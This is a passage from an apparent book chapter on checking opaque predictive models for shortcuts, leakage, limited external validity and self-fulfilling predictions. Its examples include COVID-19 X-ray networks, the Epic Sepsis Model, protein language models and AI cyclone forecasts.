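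Records can also be related because they come from the same person. The chest X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A random split by image would put many patients in both the training and test sets, and a network could then score well by recognising people.

Splitting catches memorised near-duplicates and accidents specific to one group, but it misses accidents that all the groups share. If staff at every hospital X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, the look of a portable X-ray predicts illness at every site. Overlap between training and test data can also be hard to see. Cai and colleagues describe gene-annotating language models that may score well partly because the same curated databases shaped both their training text and the test answers. These models do worse on genes with no known relatives and on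 little-studied organisms.

The check also needs groups that contain both outcomes, and many early COVID-19 datasets had none. In 2020, research groups combined one collection of positive chest X-rays with a separate collection of negative ones, and reported networks that detected the disease very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its negative images were the National Institutes of Health collection, from a single hospital. A network could get every answer right by telling the two collections apart. No split of such data can separate the disease from the source, and the AUROC is undefined within a source that has only one outcome.

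### Removing suspect inputs

The direct way to check a suspect input is to remove it and see how far the score falls. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much this can reveal. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, so it is opaque to hospitals because it is secret, not because it is large. Its inputs included antibiotics.

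Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied the check to 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They could not rebuild a proprietary model without its suspect inputs, so they excluded predictions based on when the model made them, treating an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

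| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. The model did no better than chance when a warning would have given them new information.

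The model's performance may also have fallen because it had less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore ran the same test on a simple model they had built without using doctors' orders. It fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is hard for any model, and leakage probably accounts for some of the extra loss in Epic's. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes an Epic spokesperson, who replied that several organisations had published on the model's positive effects with different workflows. A model that mostly prompts doctors to act on their own suspicions could have such effects without detecting sepsis before they do.

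Removing an input works only if nothing else carries the same information. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believed was almost impossible. The networks had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

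Gichoya and colleagues then tested each explanation they could think of for the signal, but no feature they tested could account for it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Erasing the information about bone density barely affected the networks. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole, and a trace of the signal remained even when each image was shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. The result also held for networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine.

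An earlier study of 1,296 X-rays reached an AUROC of only 0.66 for such attributes. Gichoya and colleagues suspect its training method was the reason, but they could not check without access to its data.

A diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut wherever illness or care differs by race in the training data. Other researchers had already found that X-ray models wrongly labeled Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. The race signal is a possible but unproven cause of the racial disparity. An operator cannot stop a model from using race by deleting a column marked "race", because the information is in the image itself and no one knows how to remove it. Regulators have since cleared many imaging tools, and *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* still describes unequal performance across racial groups as a concern.

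Bassi and Attux met a milder version of the problem when they cropped X-rays to the lungs to diagnose COVID-19. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they report that their network seemed to rely on areas that radiologists also considered important, but they still found evidence of bias from the source of the images.

### Feeding in inputs that should carry no signal

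The opposite check is to destroy the part of the input that should matter and keep the rest. A tester can black out the lungs in every X-ray, or shuffle the DNA sequences so that each question is paired with the wrong sequence. If the model still scores well, its accuracy comes from something else in the data. The model in the hospital example would score 0.78 if it saw only the corner of each image with the hospital's lettering.

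BioReason, a system from 2025, connects a DNA model to a language model to answer questions about genetic variants. Cai and colleagues report a test of six systems of this kind on shuffled biological inputs. BioReason and its successor, BioReason-Pro, were as accurate with the shuffled inputs as with the intact ones. The biological data therefore added nothing to their accuracy on those questions, and the language model may have relied on the accompanying text. In the developers' own results, the language model alone was right 90% of the time when the question described the gene and its pathway in words. On a different task, deciding from a DNA sequence whether a variant causes disease, it was right 49% of the time, and adding a DNA model raised this to 80%. An operator would therefore need to repeat the shuffling test for each kind of question.

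Testers can also move a single suspect detail from one image to another. Radiographers place a small marker on an X-ray to show left or right, and its style differed between the COVID-19 collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so the result was not simply due to altering the image.

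*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies a similar idea to whole datasets by training networks to detect particular shortcuts, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detector can tell the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

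This result does not rule out other shortcuts in the three datasets, because each detector tests for only one. A detector finds shortcuts that the data make possible, but a particular model might not use them. If a model's score collapses when its inputs are shuffled, the model depends on those inputs, but it may depend on the wrong part of them. A model's behaviour on blacked-out images is also limited evidence, because those images are unlike anything it was trained on.

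### Validating the model elsewhere

External validation means testing a model on data from places, times or groups other than those its developers used. If the model relied on something peculiar to the original data, its score should fall. A major advantage of this test is that nobody has to identify the peculiarity in advance.

DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks did very well on held-out images from their own sources, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers tested whether the networks were too complex, but a logistic regression and a smaller network had the same gap. They also tested whether the gap came from infected Spanish patients whose lungs looked normal, but it remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Finally, they trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer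 shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region, but those networks failed on the American data in the same way.

According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review a year into the pandemic found many models but a lack of clinically viable ones, and shortcuts were one major reason. Collecting more images may not help if the new images have the same fault.

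External validation also exposed problems with the Epic Sepsis Model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and given antibiotics late by their doctors. Part of the difference in AUROC arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis is not the one that matters to patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*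 later pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it during 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on local records. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. The AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the worst of the leakage seems to be gone.

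The new version still needs checking at each hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC also depends on which scores the tester counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies use each patient's highest score, although doctors see a stream of scores. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every prediction over the whole stay, the AUROCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. More than 100 organisations still use the first version.

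External validation does not detect accidents that are also present in the new sites' data. All four health systems in the 2026 study identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Untreated patients with sepsis therefore did not count as cases, and an alert could have prompted the orders that made someone a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, neither of which would be solved by adding a fifth health system with the same definition.

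The COVID-19 networks also had shortcuts that carried over from the American images to the Spanish ones. In both sets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and positive patients were positioned differently from negative ones. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the performance that the networks retained on the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the original performance.

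### Protein scores and the history of sequencing

Sometimes there is no other setting in which to test a model. Biologists often use a protein language model's score as a stand-in for fitness, meaning how well the protein works. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* reports that these scores are systematically higher for some species, whatever the protein. Much of the difference comes from how often each species appears in the public databases used to train the models. According to Valence Labs' summary of the work, published under the same title, species accounted for between 26% and 69% of the variation in scores among proteins of the same type, depending on the model.

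The contents of the databases depend on which species people chose to sequence. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* notes that they contain a great deal from humans, disease-causing organisms and standard laboratory species. A protein can therefore get a high score because people sequenced many of its relatives. Hou and colleagues found that proteins with more relatives in the training data tended to score higher, though with many exceptions. *Beyond Nativeness* found that the models' internal representations place viral proteins between well-modelled cellular proteins and random sequences, even though viral proteins are functional.

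The bias can mislead an engineer who uses the score to choose changes that would help an enzyme withstand heat, because the score may be higher for versions typical of heavily sequenced species than for those suited to high temperatures. The original study found that the bias could harm this kind of design.

The usual checks would probably not have found the problem. Removing close relatives from the test leaves the same species in the data, and another public database is likely to over-represent the same organisms. The researchers found it because they had thought of species as a possible accident and compared the same protein across species. Pugh et al., in *From Likelihood to Fitness*, have since developed a correction for sampling and for the shared ancestry of proteins. It needs no retraining, and it consistently improved predictions of the effects of mutations. Accuracy had stopped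 improving at the largest model sizes, but with the correction the largest models became the most accurate.

Biologists cannot always distinguish accidents of the data from biology. Related species have similar proteins because of evolution, which the models are supposed to capture. But these species also appear together in databases because people sequenced them together. Cai and colleagues think many models capture both effects and that no one can readily tell the two apart.

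### Accidents nobody suspects

Most of these checks begin with a suspicion, which usually comes from domain theory. DeGrave and colleagues knew that the edge of an X-ray has nothing to do with COVID-19, and Kamran and colleagues knew that doctors order a blood culture when they already fear sepsis. Someone without this knowledge would have had less reason to run either test and might have trusted a high score.

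In a poorly understood domain, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a general rule or a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. Nobody knows most of the rules by which stretches of DNA control genes, for example, so a model that predicts their effects well on a test could have learned either. Explanations of the model's predictions may reveal a pattern nobody thought to check for, but someone still has to recognise it as an accident. An operator who suspects few accidents will run few checks, and passing them is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on accidents.

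Knowledge of how people collected the data can partly replace domain theory. A laboratory technician can tell you which samples she processed on a Friday with a new batch of chemicals, even if she doesn't know what a gene does. The operator can train a simple model on only the site, machine, date and staff records. If it predicts the outcome better than chance, the data contain a shortcut that the opaque model may be using. The operator can then compare scores within each site or batch. DeGrave and colleagues ask dataset builders to publish this information routinely, since outsiders can rarely reconstruct it.

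Collection records would not have revealed the race signal in X-rays, which was just as strong within a single hospital. Gichoya and colleagues found it because they already had patients' race on file and thought to test whether a network could predict it.

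## Judging how far a record of accurate predictions carries

An opaque model may beat its baselines, pass the checks for shortcuts and do well at new sites without its operator knowing why it works. Some philosophers think such a record of accurate predictions can be enough to justify relying on the model. Whether it is depends on which cases the record covers, how closely future cases resemble them, and whether people acting on the predictions have changed the outcomes.

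### The case for relying on reliability

In a well-known version of the argument from 2019, the philosopher Alex John London says that if medicine accepts treatments because tests show that they work, it can accept predictions on the same terms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

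London adds that explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. Where causal knowledge is patchy, London trusts a careful test more than a plausible story about why something should work. Insisting on a less accurate model because people can read it may then lead to more deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable models against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

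London asks for much more evidence than a high test score. He would restrict each model to the decisions it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for named conditions. He wants testers to use several datasets, look for conditions in which accuracy breaks down, and run trials that compare the model with current care on outcomes that matter to patients. He thinks the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk shows the need for such limits, not for interpretable models.

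*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a more general theory, computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. This tendency has to extend to suitable cases the algorithm has not yet processed, so past successes are only evidence of reliability. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) names four sources of such evidence for computer simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

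Durán now groups the evidence for algorithms in general under three headings. Technical performance includes accuracy, data handling and tests on unfamiliar data. Scientific practice covers how well an algorithm fits accepted theories and expert knowledge. Social construction covers debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities.

Durán uses a network from 2016 to show why accuracy alone is not enough. Wu and Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it had an AUROC of 0.95. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still argues that no one is justified in believing its outputs, because accepted knowledge of its subject doesn't support it. He says the same of the network that inferred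 sexual orientation from faces.

That verdict relies on domain knowledge. In a poorly understood domain there is little accepted theory to compare a model with, so most of the evidence must come from technical performance, which Durán considers insufficient. He also leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. London's version better suits an operator in such a domain, because a trial doesn't require a theory of the domain.

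Durán also warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. The local doctors may have been wrong, but a hospital would need to find out before following the program. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, under a medical version of the theory, doctors should not blindly follow even a reliable algorithm. Blackman, who reviewed the medical debate, finds the case against opaque algorithms compelling when the algorithms act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations.

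### How models differ from drugs

Doctors can rely on drugs they don't understand because of how people test, manufacture and monitor them. Opaque models often lack these safeguards.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so the groups differ on average only in their treatment. If the treated group does better, researchers can credit the drug without knowing its mechanism. A test of accuracy doesn't compare such groups. It shows that a model's predictions matched what happened under past care, not that patients do better when doctors see the predictions. Researchers can run randomised trials of models, and London asks for them, but a held-out test or an external validation is not a substitute.

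A drug such as aspirin also has the same composition in every hospital, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model has had two versions, and hospitals tuned the second to their own records. Even an unchanged model may receive different inputs after a laboratory replaces a machine or doctors start recording something new. Patients in ordinary clinics do differ from those in drug trials, as London notes, but human biology changes slowly, while a model may depend on a hospital's local habits.

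Doctors and manufacturers report suspected drug side effects to regulators, who can then detect harms too rare to show up in a trial. But a wrong prediction often gives nobody a reason to file a report. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 2% and she dies, her doctors may reasonably conclude that she was one of the two in a hundred. The error becomes visible only when someone compares many such predictions with what happened.

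A large advantage of models over drugs is that testers can run them on thousands of stored cases without endangering anyone. The comparison with drugs supports relying on a model that has been through a trial and is still monitored, but it gives much less support to relying on one because it scored well on old records.

### The arithmetic of a record

Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of cases and a tester tries it on *n* independent ones. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

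$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a hospital system that used the model on 50,000 patients would see about 500 failures. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure, and a single failure in *n* cases raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

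The formula assumes the test cases are independent. Three hundred scans from 30 patients provide less evidence than one scan from each of 300 patients. It also assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, and that the tester can recognise a failure. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, says AlphaFold 2's record seems to justify believing that its next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation. That is reasonable if the next protein resembles those in the record. For a protein with no known relatives, only the results on other such proteins count, and there are far fewer of those results.

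A high average can also conceal a condition in which the model always fails. If the condition occurs once in 1,000 cases and the model is right in all the others, its accuracy is 99.9%. A random test may not include the condition at all:

| Random test cases | Chance that none meets the condition |
|---|---|
| 300 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

A test of 10,000 cases would probably include about ten of these failures, and the tester would still report 99.9% accuracy. To show that the failure rate within the condition is below 10%, the tester would need 30 cases of it without a failure, which would take about 30,000 random cases to collect. Searching for cases of the condition takes much less work, but the tester has to know which condition to look for. If the condition later becomes common enough to affect one case in 20, accuracy drops to 95% even though the model has not changed.

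### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this problem deliberately by controlling which storms a model learned from. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that forecast as the starting point for the next. They wanted to know whether it could forecast a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in its training data.

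Sun and colleagues trained the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to 5, and lower air pressure at the centre means a stronger storm. To remove Category 3–5 storms, they deleted every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which was a quarter of the data. They also made a control set by deleting a quarter of the data at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the network on each training set, 25 in total, from different random starting weights.

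| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms worldwide | Much too weak |
| Category 3–5 storms in the Western Pacific | Worse than with full data, but strong storms still forecast there |
| Category 3–5 storms in the North Atlantic | Worse than with full data, but strong storms still forecast there |

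The test covered 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5, defined as pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each copy forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states. The networks trained without strong storms forecast some strengthening on the first day, but this slowed sharply once the real storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa. Their forecast pressures barely went below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

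In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts by networks trained on the full data or the control set reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. Every forecast by the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate storm. A user could not have told from those forecasts that they were wrong.

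The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1–2 storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Intense cyclones cover so little of the globe at any time that errors in forecasting them hardly affect a global average.

The results for single ocean basins were more encouraging. Networks that had seen no strong storms in the Western Pacific still predicted that all the test storms there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. The networks could apply what they had learned from strong storms in one ocean to another, even though their inputs implicitly encode location.

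The models could not do the same with strong storms from outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure and remained in every training set. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in physics. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms at higher latitudes, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Meteorologists know which storms work alike, but an operator without a domain theory can't tell whether a new case is like a familiar storm in another ocean or like a storm stronger than any the model has seen.

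The experiment covered one fairly old model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. An operator in another field can ask a developer to run a similar experiment, leaving the most extreme cases out of training and then testing the model on them. This can take a lot of computing time, since training each copy of FourCastNet took about a week on four processors.

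### What newer weather models show

The newest AI weather models look better on extremes than FourCastNet did, though most of the evidence is about a slightly different question. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the European physics-based model HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several AI models. The AI models underestimated both how often records would be broken and by how much. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

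The AI models in that comparison were deterministic, meaning they gave a single forecast. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which leads the models to predict the average of the plausible outcomes. If 38°C and 42°C are equally likely, the best forecast by this measure is 40°C, which is too low whenever a 42°C record occurs. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even a perfect forecast of the average underestimates events that researchers select because they turned out to be extreme. The errors Zhang and colleagues found therefore don't prove that AI models can't extrapolate. According to Physics World, the team is now testing probabilistic models, which produce an ensemble of possible forecasts.

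*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. For the two AI ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of its disadvantage on this measure was easy to fix. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

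Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that four AI ensembles mostly beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records in 2022, with mixed results for wind. Their evidence on the most extreme heat is limited because only 28 cases exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of local variability, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. In two-day forecasts at that level, the AI advantage came almost entirely from fewer false alarms rather than better forecasts of the records that occurred. Switching the reference data also reversed some rankings.

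Record weather in one place may be ordinary in another. Global training data includes many days hotter than London's record, so forecasting a new London record may resemble the transfer between ocean basins. In a later account of the cyclone experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention similar transfer for extreme rainfall. A model could therefore forecast local records well and still fail on events that have no close match anywhere in its training data.

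A single overall verdict on a model can hide weaknesses in some of its predictions, as cyclone forecasts show. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on storms that reached at least Category 1. For 2025, FGN, a Google DeepMind model, forecast locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But it underestimated peak winds in short and medium-range forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project to compare weather models, describes earlier research that also found accurate tracks but underestimated storm strength.

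The US National Hurricane Center began including Google DeepMind's hurricane model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). In October 2026, the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. Lowry had written in September, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), that the model's track forecasts had been more accurate than the center's own so far that year. In a later article, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, he warned against assuming that other AI models are as good.

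This is strong evidence for using the DeepMind model to forecast hurricane tracks, but weaker evidence for using it to forecast wind strength. It provides little evidence about how well the model would forecast a storm more intense than any in the training data, because nobody has repeated the cyclone experiment on the current models.

### When predictions change the outcomes

Unlike hurricanes, people respond to forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict, and treats the change as a distribution shift caused by the model's use. A hospital may give extra help to patients whom a model predicts will return soon after discharge. If the help works, they don't return, and the model appears to have been wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts this with a lender that charges a higher rate to an applicant whom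 its model rates as risky. The higher rate can cause the applicant to default, and then the model appears to have been right.

A model's predictions can harm people while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

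In this example with invented numbers, the centre has 100 patients of each kind, and the model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth alone.

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy. The AUROC still rises, because tumour growth now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly. Someone monitoring only this score would conclude that the model was working better than before.

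Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting. There are two groups of patients, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model leads them to treat only one group. If treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with the better predicted outcome, the AUROC stays the same or rises. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model was beforehand, so even successful external validation doesn't rule out this kind of harm.

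In the same setting, the direction of the change can show whether the model did harm, provided that the operator knows the earlier policy:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

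The first row covers a common case, in which doctors give a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the AUROC falls. An operator who withdrew the model because of that fall would end a successful policy. Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and a performance score can also change because the patients have changed. The table is therefore better for exposing a bad inference than for judging an actual deployment.

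Calibration is another common measure. A model is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For example, 30% of the patients with a predicted 30% chance of survival should survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive. A calibration check would show that something had changed, but not whether the model had caused harm.

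Retraining could make matters worse. A model trained on the new records would correctly predict a 30% chance of survival for those patients, and its good calibration would seem to give the centre even better grounds for denying them treatment.

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best remedy is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other things may have changed at the same time. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test, OP-AB, for the narrower question of whether predictions affect outcomes at all, and suggests repeating it because the answer may change. All of these methods can be used without understanding the model, but someone must still decide which outcomes count as good.

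### Monitoring a model in use

After deployment, an operator can monitor a model's inputs, its predictions and the eventual outcomes. Inputs are available immediately. If the average age of patients jumps or a laboratory value starts arriving in different units, a statistical comparison with the training data, called drift detection, can catch the change. Drift detection can produce many false alarms, because an operator who tests 100 stable inputs every week at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five alarms a week by chance.

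Monitoring a model's inputs can't detect a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate from a disease. The patients, their X-rays and the model's predictions may look the same as before, although the predicted risks of death are now twice as high as they should be. To notice this, the operator needs data on outcomes, which may take years to arrive. A model that predicts illness ten years ahead could be wrong for most of a decade before its record showed it.

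There also have to be many outcomes. Suppose a model's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% in a clinic that sees 100 cases a month. The clinic would have a 26% chance of seeing two or more failures in a month at the old rate, and a 40% chance of seeing one or none at the new rate. No rule based on a single month could reliably distinguish the two rates, so the clinic would have to wait longer or pool its records with other clinics.

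Monitoring accuracy alone is also a mistake when predictions affect treatment, and van Amsterdam and colleagues see the same problem in regulators' guidance. They suggest tracking who gets treated and how patients in important groups fare. Operators can make a better comparison by keeping a randomly chosen share of cases outside the model's influence, because the outcomes of those cases show what would have happened without it. They can't do this where withholding the model would be unethical.

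### Models that abstain

Developers can have a model abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. The simplest guarantee for the cases it does answer comes from the arithmetic above. The developer fixes a confidence threshold, collects fresh test cases that pass it, and counts the errors. If there are none in 300, the error rate among answered cases is probably below 1%, as long as the test cases are independent and future cases come from the same mix.

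A method called conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a developer has 99 cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Each gets a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability it gave to the true answer. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new case, the set *C* contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off:

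$$\Pr\bigl(y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}})\bigr)\ge 0.9$$

The model can then abstain whenever the set contains no answers or more than one. The guarantee holds for any model, however opaque, and requires no theory of the domain, so it is attractive to an operator who understands neither the model nor the subject.

However, the 90% applies to all cases together, and accuracy can be lower among cases that get a single answer. In a yes-or-no task, a set that contains both answers is always right. If half the sets contain both, all the errors fall in the other half, and up to 20% of the single answers could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over conditions, so it can hold even if the model fails every time in a condition that affects one case in 1,000. Developers can calibrate separately for such a condition, but only if someone has identified it.

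Exchangeability is a strong assumption as well. It fails if the patients change, if doctors change their treatments, or if the model's own predictions alter the outcomes. Some versions adjust the cut-off as results arrive, but they work only if outcomes are known quickly, and they control the error rate only over the long run.

Abstention would probably not have helped with the cyclones. A common rule is to abstain when several copies of a model give different predictions, but every copy trained without strong storms predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. Another rule is to abstain when the input differs from the training data, but many of the forecasts began while the storm was still weak, so their inputs resembled the training data even though the outcome was unprecedented.

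Someone also has to handle the cases that the model declines. A dermatologist can examine a mole herself or order a biopsy, but an operator in a poorly understood domain may have nothing better than the baseline to fall back on. The operator should test that baseline on the declined cases, which are likely to be harder than average.

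## Reading explanations of individual predictions

A model's track record shows how often it is right, but not why it gave one patient a high score. Doctors and loan officers often want a reason before they act. The people affected often want one too, though their legal right to an explanation is still debated. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Such methods work on almost any model, so they seem to let an operator keep an opaque model's accuracy and also get reasons for its predictions. Rudin objects that these reasons are often wrong. Recent mathematical work raises the further concern that even a correctly computed explanation may leave its reader knowing nothing more about how the model behaves.

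### Gradients, counterfactuals and SHAP

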